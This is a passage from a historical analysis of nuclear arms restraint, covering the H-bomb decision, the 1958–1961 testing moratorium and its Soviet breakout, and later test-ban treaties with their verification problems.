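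Bush thought that violations of such an agreement could be detected without inspections. The advisers had stressed in 1949 that calculation could not prove that a design worked, so a country that wanted a reliable weapon would have to explode one. The fission explosion needed to ignite the bomb would throw radioactive debris high into the air, and the wind would carry it across borders. The United States had detected the first Soviet atomic test from such fallout. Fusion leaves further traces, because its very fast neutrons change the uranium in a bomb in ways that ordinary fission does not. American chemists could therefore tell a thermonuclear test from an atomic one without entering the Soviet Union.

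Fallout would reveal a test but not the preparations for it, so either side could have hedged by continuing its calculations and stockpiling parts. By the time the other side detected the debris, the violator would know that its design worked but would not yet have a usable weapon. The American test device weighed about 80 tons, and officials expected to need about 18 months after a successful test to add a bomb to the stockpile. If detection took a few weeks, the other side would still have had most of that time to respond.

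A ban would also have needed a limit on how much fusion a bomb could use. The 1949 advisers had supported boosted bombs, which contain fusion fuel, and the United States tested one in 1951. A rule that allowed boosting would have encouraged each side to build ever larger "boosted" bombs, much as Japan built warships just outside the treaty definitions.

Acheson would not try to stop a project with so much momentum. By September, according to a note held by the Truman Library (1952), the panel's members were wondering whether to write a report at all, because it might leak. The device, code-named Mike, exploded on schedule with a force of about 10 megatons (10 million tons of TNT).

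### The Soviet programme

Soviet work began well before Truman's decision. German Goncharov, a physicist who helped to design the 1955 bomb, later drew on Soviet archives to date its stages:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1945 | Soviet intelligence obtains an outline of the American Super |
| June 1946 | A small group under Yakov Zel'dovich begins theoretical work |
| March 1948 | Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, hands over a detailed description |
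| June 1948 | The government orders a feasibility study; a second group, which includes Andrei Sakharov, joins |
| August 1949 | First Soviet atomic test |
| February 1950 | The government orders the development of a hydrogen bomb |
| August 1953 | Test of the "Layer Cake", about 400 kilotons |
| November 1955 | Test of a two-stage bomb, about 1.6 megatons |

The Layer Cake, which the Soviets tested in 1953, surrounded an atomic bomb with alternating layers of fusion fuel and uranium, a design that limited its power. In a two-stage bomb, radiation from an atomic explosion compresses a separate fusion unit, which designers can make very large. Americans who counted the 1953 test as a hydrogen bomb thought the Soviets were nine months behind. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) classes the Layer Cake as a big boosted fission bomb, and by that classification the Soviets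 were three years behind.

Historians still disagree about what started the full Soviet effort. Writing before the archives opened, Bundy found no evidence of hesitation in Moscow. But Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* reports that after a conference in June 1949 recommended further work, Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project, made no new administrative decisions until 31 January 1950, the day of Truman's announcement. Within four days a high-level committee was discussing the bomb. This suggests that Truman turned a Soviet study into a weapons programme, though Beria might have acted soon without him. His scientists had been busy with the atomic bomb until August 1949, and in December the laboratory's chief was already assigning more theorists to the hydrogen bomb.

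Espionage probably did more to alarm Soviet leaders than to supply them with a design. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, they read Fuchs's papers as proof of an intensive American effort at a time when the Super had low priority in the United States. The papers did describe using radiation to compress fusion fuel in the bomb's igniter, but Goncharov writes in *The Race Accelerates* that Soviet physicists found this version too complex and made it a backup. It remains unclear whether any of them remembered it when they arrived at the two-stage design in 1954. Sakharov's memoirs are oddly vague about who thought of that design, though they clearly credit the earlier ideas.

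In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York, first director of America's second weapons laboratory, suggests that fallout from Mike may have given the Russians useful clues. The Soviet record makes this doubtful. A year after Mike, the Soviet government ordered a bigger single-stage bomb, a design that turned out to be a dead end. The breakthrough came in March and April 1954, just after a 15-megaton American test. According to Goncharov, that explosion convinced Soviet scientists, who had already ruled out the alternatives, that a good design existed. They seem to have learned more from knowing that the Americans had succeeded than from any debris, and a standstill would have denied them that knowledge too.

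### Would Moscow have exploited American restraint?

Andrei Sakharov, who invented the Layer Cake bomb design and later became a leading dissident, wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen any American renunciation of the hydrogen bomb, temporary or permanent, as either a clever feint or stupidity. EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov* quotes him as writing that their response in both cases would have been to "avoid the trap and immediately take advantage of the enemy's stupidity."

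Sakharov did not favor the arms race, having objected to renewed Soviet testing in 1961, and he knew the Soviet system from inside. But in 1949 he was a theorist in his late twenties who first visited the weapons laboratory that June. He took no part in Stalin's and Beria's decisions, so his account of their thinking is an informed guess, written decades later. His account also counts most strongly against the majority's proposal to renounce the bomb without asking for anything in return. A mutual ban would have given Stalin something to lose by testing. Stalin might still have suspected a trick, and in 1952 he would have had some reason to, because the Americans had a device almost ready and could have broken a standstill long before he could.

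Sakharov may have been right that the Soviet Union would have tried to exploit American restraint, but York argued that it would have gained little. He assumed that the United States would drop the Super in 1950 but continue work on theory, boosted bombs and large fission bombs, and that the Soviet Union would go ahead with its own hydrogen bomb. The Soviet test of August 1953 would then have set off an American crash programme. The Mike test came 33 months after Truman's decision, so a programme of similar length would have led to an American test in the spring of 1956. York thought that better computers might have brought this forward to September 1955.

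| First two-stage test | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| Soviet Union | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

In the worst case, the Russians would have led by about five months, but turning a prototype into a sizeable force typically takes several years. The United States would also have had more bomb factories, a much larger atomic stockpile, and a 500-kiloton fission bomb, which it tested in November 1952. By the two-thirds rule, the Soviet bomb of 1955 would have devastated only a little more than twice the area that the fission bomb could, and Mike about seven times as much.

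This argument that the leading country can safely wait is technically persuasive. Its weakest point is the American timetable. Teller and Ulam had their idea during the final calculations for a 1951 experiment that was part of the Super programme. York expected work on boosted bombs to lead to the same idea in time, but nobody could have predicted when. His scenario also assumes that the United States would hedge. A government that took the majority's moral language seriously and let its theorists move to other work would have been slower to recover.

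Strauss thought that the Soviet Union would never have allowed the United States time to catch up. Bundy called this "almost surely nonsense" but accepted York's case only on technical grounds. He doubted that any president could have survived an apparent Soviet breakthrough after choosing to abstain, and he thought that Truman decided correctly on the evidence put before him. But he objected that this evidence left out the option of a ban on thermonuclear tests. A president could have defended a ban more easily than abstention, because research could have continued and a Soviet explosion would have released the United States from its promise. Bundy had a stake in the idea, having served on the 1952 panel, but he didn't claim that Stalin would have accepted a ban.

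On the existing record, Sakharov's account of Soviet intentions and York's estimate of the risk of delay could both be right. The Soviets were working on a hydrogen bomb before Truman made his decision, so he had good grounds for thinking they could build one. Their early work is weaker evidence that they would have rejected a ban, and it doesn't show how much the United States would have lost by waiting a few years. But opponents of the Super can't show that an agreement was missed either, because any agreement needed Stalin's consent and nobody asked for it. Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the Mike test. York hoped a longer delay might have left the question to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who took more interest in limiting arms, but he gave them much less than an even chance of stopping the weapon.

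## The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958–1961

From November 1958 to the end of August 1961, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union exploded no nuclear weapons. They had signed no agreement. Each government had declared its own halt in its own words, and no inspectors checked compliance. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium with its largest series of tests up to that time, which it had prepared in secret while its diplomats were still discussing a permanent ban.

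### The road to 31 October 1958

Radioactive fallout had turned much of the world against testing. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the three powers between 1953 and 1958. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. That May, President Dwight Eisenhower told his National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and that accepting a moratorium would put the Russians in a difficult position. But the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon wanted to keep testing, and he did not overrule them.

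The Soviet Union was the first to announce a halt to testing, on 31 March 1958, and it reserved the right to resume if the United States and Britain carried on. It gave up little at the time, because it had just finished a test series, while the Americans were about to begin one in the Pacific, called Hardtack. Three days before the announcement, the President's Science Advisory Committee (1958) had sent the White House a report in which a working group under the physicist Hans Bethe called a halt before the end of Hardtack undesirable and practically not feasible. The group could not agree on whether a lasting halt would help or harm the United States militarily, but it was more confident about monitoring. It wanted about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China, with immediate access for mobile teams to suspicious sites, and it expected the full network to take about two years to build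 after an agreement.

That summer Western and communist scientists met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban. This Conference of Experts studied four ways of detecting an explosion: sampling the air for debris, listening for sound waves, recording tremors in the ground and picking up the electromagnetic pulse. It concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the air as small as one kiloton, and it expected them to catch 90 percent of underground explosions of five kilotons or more. It did not settle who would staff the posts, which was a question about spying as much as science, or who would decide when a suspicious tremor called for an inspection.

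The experts finished on 21 August. The next day Eisenhower proposed that treaty talks begin on 31 October, and offered to suspend American tests for one year from that date "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". Britain made a similar offer. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) reports that the State Department wanted the pause to satisfy public opinion and give the talks a good start. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to test until a treaty came into force, and the one-year limit partly eased their objections. Officials also considered stopping only atmospheric tests, which are much easier to detect, but dropped the idea because they thought the public would misunderstand it.

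The offer left ten weeks for testing, and all three powers used them. The United States fired 37 shots in Nevada in September and October. Britain finished a series at Christmas Island in the Pacific. The Soviet Union, released from its March promise by the Western tests, resumed testing in September. The Americans stopped on 30 October. The Soviet Union fired two more shots, on 1 and 3 November, and then stopped.

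### What each government had promised

The two November shots are sometimes called the first Soviet violation. They weren't one, because Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had accepted Eisenhower's date for the talks but not his moratorium. They did release the United States from its own offer. Eisenhower said so on 7 November, and added that the Americans would hold back anyway for the time being. The later promises were no better matched:

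| Date | Government | What it undertook | What would release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1958 | Soviet Union | To stop testing | Further Western tests |
| August 1958 | United States and Britain | To withhold tests for a year from 31 October | Soviet tests |
| November 1958 | United States | To continue the halt for the time being | Its own decision |
| August 1959 | United States | Not to test before the end of the year | The end of the year |
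| August 1959 | Britain | Not to test while the talks remained useful | Its own judgement of the talks |
| August 1959 | Soviet Union | Not to resume | Western tests |
| December 1959 | United States | To announce any resumption in advance | Already free to resume |
| June 1961 | Soviet Union, privately | Not to test before the United States did | American tests |

On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower announced that the American moratorium would expire at the end of the year. The United States would then be free to test, he said, promising only to give notice first. Khrushchev told the Supreme Soviet in January 1960 that his own pledge still stood. So for the last twenty months of the halt, of the two countries, only the Soviet Union was under a promise not to test.

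France complicated the Soviet pledge. It had not joined the moratorium, and it exploded its first atomic bomb in the Sahara on 13 February 1960 and its fourth on 25 April 1961. Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet negotiator, warned that French testing might compel his country to resume. But the Soviet Union had promised not to test unless the Western powers resumed, and France was testing for the first time, not resuming. Moscow also kept its pledge for eighteen months after the first French test. Jacobson and Stein think the Soviet concern may still have been real, because France was a member of NATO, its bombs would strengthen the alliance, and Britain and the United States had shown that they could not or would not stop the French tests.

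### The fear of secret tests

Most of the Western argument about the moratorium concerned hidden underground explosions. When the Geneva talks resumed in January 1959, the American delegates presented measurements from the last Nevada tests, which suggested that the Conference of Experts had been too optimistic about telling explosions from earthquakes. A panel of seismologists also estimated that about twice as many earthquakes as previously thought were large enough to resemble a given explosion. Then the physicist Albert Latter calculated that a bomb set off in a large enough cavity would shake the ground much less. Burr and Montford write that the American revision later proved mistaken, but at the time it hardened the dispute over inspections.

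Since nobody built the control posts, neither side could be sure of catching a small underground test. In the summer of 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky whether the Soviet Union was cheating. The panel replied that secret testing was feasible, that it had no evidence either way, and that the United States had no urgent technical need to resume testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disputed this. Edward Teller, the physicist who had led the campaign for the hydrogen bomb, said publicly that the Soviet Union had been testing underground all along. Russia's official list of tests, published in 1996, has none between 3 November 1958 and 1 September 1961.

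American intelligence had been more worried that the Soviet Union would openly abandon a moratorium. A 1957 estimate cited by Bethe's group held that if Soviet leaders felt an overriding need to test and the risk of being caught was reasonably high, they would probably denounce the moratorium and try to blame the West. A later estimate, written after July 1959 and published by the Office of the Historian as *Probable Soviet Position on Nuclear Weapons Testing*, predicted that Moscow would refrain from testing for the time being unless the United States tested. It listed what Soviet designers would want to test, including weapons of more than eight megatons, but judged none of these tests urgent. It also warned that Moscow might become less willing to refrain if a long time passed without an agreement. The 1957 estimate had described, about four years ahead, how the moratorium would end, though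 neither estimate predicted when.

### The hydronuclear experiments

The United States, meanwhile, carried out explosions that came close to breaking the moratorium. In 1959 the Los Alamos weapons laboratory discovered that some bombs already in service might not be safe in an accident. A nuclear weapon of that period used ordinary high explosive to squeeze uranium or plutonium until a chain reaction began. Designers wanted each weapon to be "one-point safe", meaning that an accident that set off the explosive at any single point would produce no nuclear yield. In June two Los Alamos designers, Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, reported that the result seemed to depend heavily on which point was set off. This put in doubt the safety of four weapon systems that had become operational the year before.

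The moratorium ruled out the full tests that would have answered the question. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes what Los Alamos did instead. The laboratory took a weapon's explosive assembly and put in too little uranium or plutonium for a chain reaction to start. It fired this underground, measured the result, and built another with slightly more. The small increases let the team see a chain reaction begin while it still released almost no energy, and estimate from that how the complete weapon would behave. The first series of nine shots ran from 12 January to 11 February 1960. Los Alamos fired 35 shots in all, and Livermore, the other weapons laboratory, fired a smaller number in Nevada.

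Most of the shots released energy equivalent to a thousandth of a pound of explosive or less. The largest, in June 1961, released the equivalent of four-tenths of a pound, which is less than a five-millionth of a kiloton. Not all of the shots were strictly about safety, since one group of them was used to gather data on how the metals behave under compression.

No American or Soviet declaration had defined a nuclear test, so whether the experiments kept within the moratorium depends on how the term is interpreted. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, insisted that Eisenhower understand exactly what he was approving. The Atomic Energy Commission promised the president that no shot would exceed one pound. At the end of December 1959, Bradbury learned that Eisenhower had approved the experiments and that such an experiment had been ruled "not a nuclear weapon test". Eisenhower said publicly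 that week that the United States would continue "laboratory-type experiments", but the government did not announce these and kept a statement ready in case they leaked.

The ruling was reasonable. Thorn and Westervelt propose that an explosion counts as nuclear when its fission energy per gram is comparable to that of high explosive, and these shots were far below that. Herbert Scoville, a former official who opposed nuclear testing, agreed that they weren't bomb tests. Still, the United States decided secretly what its own promise covered, and the Soviet Union had no chance to object. If Soviet scientists had done the same at one pound, or at a thousand, the Americans would not have known.

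The work led Los Alamos to identify a safer version of one weapon, which it could install immediately because it had tested that version before the moratorium. Changes to another weapon had to wait until full testing resumed. When a bomber crashed over Palomares, Spain, in 1966, the high explosive in two of its bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but produced no nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt say that without the safer version, such an accident would have been over a thousand times more likely to cause a significant nuclear explosion.

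### How ready the Americans were

The fullest account of American preparations is William Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985). Ogle writes as someone who had to rebuild the test programme, which he had been part of since the first atomic explosion in 1945. He was scientific deputy to the military commanders of the Pacific test operations just before and after the moratorium, and later led the test division at Los Alamos.

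The US testing organization shrank unevenly during the moratorium. In late 1959 the Secretary of Defense, Thomas Gates, ordered all military preparations for testing to stop at the new year. The Air Force's Special Weapons Center went from about a thousand people in 1958 to 14 in 1961. The office of some sixty officers and men who had planned the logistics of the Pacific tests disappeared in the summer of 1959, which Ogle considered the biggest loss. The joint task force that ran those tests closed on 30 June 1961, two months before it would have been needed.

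The laboratories did better because they found related work that used the same skills. Livermore studied peaceful uses of nuclear explosions, such as digging harbours, and did much of the seismic detection research. Los Alamos moved testing staff to nuclear rocket engines. By the end of the moratorium Nevada had eight or ten underground sites that could take a full-scale explosion, and Ogle admits that seismic research and weapons-effects work had served as cover for building some of them. In May 1961 General Austin Betts, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons programme, wrote that any disclosure of fuller preparations might suggest that the United States was "not negotiating in good faith at Geneva". Some work went ahead in June, with the tunnelling charged to seismic research. In July reporters toured the site and wrote about the tunnels.

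The U.S. preparations were a small hedge that could have supported a handful of underground tests but no atmospheric series. Kennedy had ruled out larger preparations because he thought they could not stay secret and the world would take them for a decision to test.

Kennedy was under strong pressure to resume testing. In February 1961 the Joint Chiefs urged him to resume if sixty days of talks brought no agreement, and by July a Gallup poll showed the public in favour of testing by more than two to one. The laboratories were divided. John Foster, Livermore's director, wanted tests immediately, in part to develop the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation. Bradbury and his colleague Carson Mark saw no strong military urgency. Kennedy asked some of the Panofsky panel whether they would resume underground tests if the Soviet Union then resumed tests in the atmosphere. Foster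 said yes, but Panofsky and Bradbury said no. Bradbury thought the Soviet Union might overtake a United States that tested only underground. The Western position on a test ban was also winning support abroad, and Kennedy decided to wait.

### The Soviet preparations

At Vienna on 3 and 4 June 1961 Khrushchev told Kennedy that the Soviet Union would not resume testing until the United States did. Andrei Gromyko, his foreign minister, told the American Secretary of State the same. Preparations had almost certainly begun by then. Experts whom Jacobson and Stein cite put the time needed for the coming series at six months at the least, and more probably a year or longer. From this the two authors infer that work was under way by 21 March 1961, when the Kennedy administration presented its first proposals in Geneva, and they suggest that it may have begun soon after the summit conference of May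 1960 collapsed. (That conference broke up after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. It had seemed close to a partial agreement on testing.)

The date of the Soviet decision to resume testing is harder to establish than the preparations for it. In his memoirs Andrei Sakharov, by then the leading Soviet weapons designer, describes a Kremlin meeting of political leaders and nuclear scientists on 10 July 1961, at which Khrushchev announced that tests would resume in the autumn. Sakharov passed him a note arguing that new tests would mainly benefit the United States and would endanger the talks and the cause of disarmament. At dinner, in front of everyone, Khrushchev replied that Sakharov should leave politics to the politicians, and that he himself would be a jellyfish if he listened to such people. Khrushchev's memoirs describe Sakharov appealing to him by telephone only a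 day or two before the tests began. Both men were recalling events many years later, but Sakharov's version is more detailed and fits the work that followed.

If he had the date right, Khrushchev misled the Americans again within three weeks. At the end of July he told John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, that Soviet scientists were pressing him to test a 100-megaton bomb and that the Berlin crisis had strengthened their case, but that he had so far put off the decision. McCloy reported the conversation to Kennedy. Arthur Dean, the American negotiator in Geneva, was also cabling that he expected Soviet tests. The United States increased its surveillance, but it had sent no spy planes over the Soviet Union since May 1960, and these warnings were not proof.

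That same summer, Dean and McCloy had offered to let Soviet or neutral experts examine the American test sites if the Soviet Union would open its own. Soviet officials refused more than once, calling the idea "impractical". Inspections would have been awkward for both sides, but much more so for the Soviet Union.

The Berlin crisis was a large part of why Khrushchev resumed testing when he did. At Vienna he had threatened to sign a peace treaty with East Germany that would end Western rights in the city. In July Kennedy asked Congress for more troops, and on 13 August East Germany began to close the border. A show of nuclear force suited this contest, but these events can't explain test preparations that had begun months earlier. Soviet soldiers and weapons designers had also been waiting nearly three years to try new weapons.

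On the night of 30–31 August, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing. It blamed the German crisis and the French tests, and claimed that the United States was only waiting for a pretext to begin underground explosions. The first test of the new Soviet series took place on 1 September.

Foster's foreword to Ogle's book lists 45 shots in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton. The Russian list of 1996 gives 59 for the year, including small ones that American instruments missed or could not separate. The largest was fired on 30 October, three days after the United Nations General Assembly had asked the Soviet Union not to fire it. Western analysts estimated its yield at 58 megatons or, in Foster's figure, 63, while the Russian figure is 50. Sakharov's team had replaced the uranium around the fusion fuel with lead, and Bethe estimated that with uranium the same bomb would have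 reached 100 megatons or more. Its designers later said the project began at the July meeting, which means they built the bomb in under four months, so the most famous shot of the series is poor evidence of how long the others had been in preparation.

### Breach, abandonment or deception

All three words are accurate, but they apply to different promises. The Soviet Union abandoned the moratorium openly, announcing its decision and then testing in the atmosphere, where everyone could detect the explosions. It broke no agreement with the United States, which had declared itself free to test twenty months before. It did break its own 1959 pledge, unless French tests count as the West resuming testing. It also broke the private assurance Khrushchev gave at Vienna. He gave it knowing that France had already carried out all four of its tests, so he could hardly claim afterwards that they had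 released him from it.

The Soviet Union deceived the United States through its test preparations and what Khrushchev said about them. The Americans had also readied a test site in Nevada, on a small scale and as a precaution, and the Soviet charge that Washington was preparing underground shots had some basis. But the two sides were preparing very different things, and Kennedy had just rejected his military's advice to test. He felt personally deceived, and said later that year that if the Soviet Union fooled the Americans twice, it would be the Americans' own fault.

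In the terms used for other cases, this was hedging followed by a breakout. The detection lag was close to zero for the explosions but at least five months for the preparations, which the Americans learned of for certain only when Moscow told them.

### How long the answer took

Kennedy did not announce American tests at once, although some of his advisers wanted him to, because he preferred to let the Soviet Union take the blame. On 3 September he and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, proposed that all three powers stop atmospheric tests immediately, without international inspection. The offer would have let the Soviet Union keep whatever it had learned. The officials who drafted it were willing to carry it out but did not expect Khrushchev to accept, and he refused on 9 September.

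The United States began a minor series of underground tests on 15 September, two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing. On 2 November Kennedy announced preparations for atmospheric tests, and the first took place on 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet resumption. In a repeated game, cheating benefits a country only if its rival responds too late. The same reasoning applies here, except that the delay depended on readiness and politics, and hardly at all on detection. About two of the eight months passed before Kennedy ordered preparations, and he spent part of the rest persuading an ally.

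Washington wanted to test on Christmas Island, which its ally Britain ruled, because it had doubts about returning to Eniwetok, its old Pacific site in islands it held in trust for the United Nations. Macmillan disliked the prospect of another round of atmospheric testing, but he could not easily refuse while he depended on the Americans for a test site and for help with weapons. He agreed in principle when he met Kennedy in Bermuda in December 1961, then wrote in January 1962 to urge one more attempt at disarmament before the tests went ahead. The two governments announced the arrangement in February. Britain carried out its own first test after the moratorium underground in Nevada on 1 March.

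The Pacific series, called Dominic, consisted of 36 shots between April and November 1962. It included the only American test of an operational ballistic missile from launch to nuclear explosion, a Polaris fired from a submarine. Ogle describes at length how the organizers improvised to mount the series in a few months, when they had to find or rebuild aircraft, ships and an island airfield. The Soviet Union began another series that August.

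### What the Soviet Union gained

American reviewers had plenty of evidence from the debris that the Soviet bombs left in the air. Kennedy reported their findings in a broadcast on 2 March 1962, saying that the Soviet series showed sophisticated technology and had brought substantial gains. More than half the shots were for developing new weapons, especially powerful ones, and a main aim was to get a larger explosion from a lighter warhead. Lighter warheads mattered for missiles, and the Soviet Union had test-fired several long-range missiles in September 1961, during the series. Kennedy feared that the Soviet Union might draw ahead if it tested again while the West made no further progress, but he did not claim that it already had.

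The giant bomb frightened people, which was probably its main purpose, but it was less useful as a weapon than it looked. The area a bomb devastates grows with roughly the two-thirds power of its yield, so 50 megatons would destroy about fourteen times the area that one megaton would. Fourteen one-megaton bombs would do the same with little more than a quarter of the energy, and they would fit on missiles. The giant bomb weighed about 27 tonnes. It needed a specially altered aircraft to carry it and a parachute to slow its fall so that the crew had time to escape.

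In August 1963, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara told the Senate that he thought the Soviet Union was ahead in very high-yield weapons, which the United States had chosen not to pursue, and that the United States was ahead in the smaller weapons that made up most of its forces. According to official counts published since, the Soviet Union conducted 138 tests in 1961 and 1962, and the United States conducted 106. The Soviet head start thus shrank within about a year but did not disappear.

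The Soviet gain is even smaller when compared with a world in which both sides had kept testing from 1958. American scientists were well ahead when the halt began, having run more than twice as many tests. Without the halt, Soviet designers would have learned by 1960 some of what they learned in the autumn of 1961. American restraint gave them roughly eight months in which they could test in the atmosphere and their rivals couldn't. They exploited that time and gained real knowledge of weapons, but this did not change which side was stronger. In October 1961, while the tests were still going on, the Pentagon's second-ranking official announced that American forces could strike back after a surprise attack with at least as much as the Soviet Union could deliver in the attack itself. Khrushchev admitted something similar in his memoirs, writing that he had never wanted inspectors because they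 would have found the Soviet Union "in a relatively weak position".

The American laboratories later said the moratorium had done much more harm. The epilogue to Ogle's book, which four colleagues added after his death in 1984, claims that if the halt had continued, a large part of the American stockpile would have been in serious trouble by the mid-1960s, because designers had certified weapons without testing them and some later failed. It also concedes that most, if not all, of the weapons tested at Christmas Island "performed admirably". One of the four colleagues was Donald Westervelt, and the epilogue relies on testimony by Robert Thorn, so the book and the report on the hydronuclear experiments are not independent sources. Foster, who wrote the foreword, had been the keenest advocate of testing in 1961. All of them were writing in 1985–1987, when the Soviet Union was proposing a new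 moratorium and the laboratories opposed one. The failures they describe may well be genuine, and they bear on how long a country can safely go without testing, but they do not show that Moscow gained from the American halt, since Soviet weapons went untested for the same three years.

### Kennedy's lesson

In the same broadcast, Kennedy said the United States now knew enough about secret preparations and the advantages of a long test series "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He said it would also be impossible to keep American preparations permanently up to date during a moratorium, because good scientists would not spend years preparing for an experiment that might never take place, and the country could not keep large laboratories on standby until another country broke its word.

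The inspections then under negotiation would not have prevented the Soviet Union from resuming tests in 1961, because they were meant to detect secret explosions and the Soviet Union had set off none. Only a right to visit test sites before any explosion could have revealed the preparations. Kennedy demanded a ban on preparing to test for a time, but his administration dropped it. The two draft treaties that the United States and Britain proposed in August 1962 did not cover preparations, and the American negotiator Arthur Dean announced that the United States intended to stay ready to test. Officials had decided that a quick series of American tests in reply would deter a violation better than any treaty clause.

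They had adopted the policy that Kennedy had called impossible five months earlier, and it worked for a while. When the Senate debated the 1963 treaty against atmospheric tests, the Joint Chiefs insisted on a standing ability to resume them, and the government paid for special aircraft and regular exercises. But as a return to atmospheric testing seemed less likely, the programme lost its funding and its experienced people, and Ogle's editors record that it had in practice expired by 1975.

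## Nuclear test limits since 1963

In 1962 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were all testing nuclear weapons again. On 5 August 1963 the three signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. It allows them underground, as long as no radioactive debris leaves the testing country's territory. The negotiators made this exception because they could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground tests.

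### Three inspections or seven

An underground nuclear explosion and an earthquake shake the ground differently. The explosion pushes rock outward in every direction and produces mainly compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along their path. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault and produces stronger shear waves, which move the ground sideways. A distant station can compare the two kinds of wave if the event is large. If it is small, the weaker waves are lost in background noise and the station records a tremor of unknown cause. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some of these tremors.

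Their usual figure was 20 inspections a year, which Burr and Montford trace to a plan to sample 20 percent of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. Washington later treated eight to ten as enough to deter cheating, and in February 1963 its negotiators came down to seven. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how the inspectors would work. Moscow usually offered three. It withdrew that offer in late 1961 and offered two or three again at the end of 1962.

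In October 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean discussed the number of on-site inspections with a Soviet deputy foreign minister. The Soviets understood him to say that three or four a year would be enough, while Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev therefore believed that accepting three met the American demand. In April 1963 he told Norman Cousins, an American editor, that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three because he thought this would settle the matter, and that he would not go back to them for more.

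How much did the difference between three and seven matter? A 20 percent sample of 20 implies about 100 unidentified tremors a year. Suppose that inspectors visit m of these, chosen at random, and that n of them are really secret tests. The chance that they visit at least one test is

1 − C(100 − n, m)/C(100, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a.

| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting a single secret test | Chance of visiting at least one of ten |
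|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

None of the three quotas would have been likely to catch a lone test. Against a series of ten, which a country developing a new weapon might well need, seven inspections gave about even odds of catching at least one test, and three gave about one in four. Real inspectors would have improved these odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but buried tests are hard to find even from nearby, which would have lowered them. The dispute therefore had some technical basis, but hardly enough to explain why a comprehensive ban failed over four inspections a year. Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies, and Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where conservative Republicans wanted an ironclad system.

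Until late spring Khrushchev also rejected a treaty that did not ban underground tests. He changed his mind after Kennedy's conciliatory speech at American University in June, and the negotiators finished the text in Moscow in July.

### Testing moves underground

The three original signatories did stop testing in the atmosphere. They then tested more than twice as many devices underground as they had tested everywhere before the treaty. The approximate counts are:

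| | Above ground or under water, to August 1963 | Underground, to August 1963 | Above ground or under water, after | Underground, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 115 | 0 | 700 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| France (did not sign) | 4 | 4 | 46 | 156 |
| China (did not sign) | 0 | 0 | 23 | 22 |

Testing underground was circumvention, as with the cruisers and carriers of the 1920s, but the negotiators had deliberately allowed it, and both sides made full use of it. The treaty's clearest success was in public health.

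Compliance was good, though not perfect. In January 1965 a Soviet nuclear explosion meant to dig a reservoir in Kazakhstan released radioactive debris that reached Japan. Some American tests leaked too, and each government accused the other of letting radioactivity cross borders. None of these leaks gave anyone a military advantage. A more serious suspected violation came in September 1979, when an American satellite recorded a double flash, typical of an atmospheric nuclear explosion, over the ocean south of Africa. Many analysts attribute it to Israel, which had ratified the treaty. A White House panel doubted that the flash came from a bomb, and no country has admitted to a test.

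France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Kennedy had hoped the 1963 treaty would isolate China and slow its weapons programme, but China exploded its first bomb in October 1964. *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr, 2010) reports that President Jimmy Carter secretly offered in January 1979 to help Beijing test underground, and that State Department officials worried this would undermine support for a complete ban.

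### The 150-kiloton limit

In 1974 President Richard Nixon wanted a treaty to sign at his summit with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. The two governments hastily negotiated the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. It was to take effect on 31 March 1976, and both countries used the interval to test larger weapons. Neither ratified it, but both said they would respect the limit.

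Other countries cannot directly measure the yield of an underground explosion. Seismologists estimate it from the explosion's magnitude, a logarithmic measure of how strongly the ground shakes. Burr records that American officials in 1965 considered a limit of magnitude 4.75, which would have made this conversion unnecessary. However, it would have let a country whose rock muffles the shaking test bigger bombs than one whose rock transmits it well.

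American and Soviet rock differed in just this way. Under Nevada the upper mantle is hot and absorbs much of a seismic wave. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that lets the wave through. For explosions in hard rock, seismologists later arrived at approximately these relations, with the yield Y in kilotons:

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

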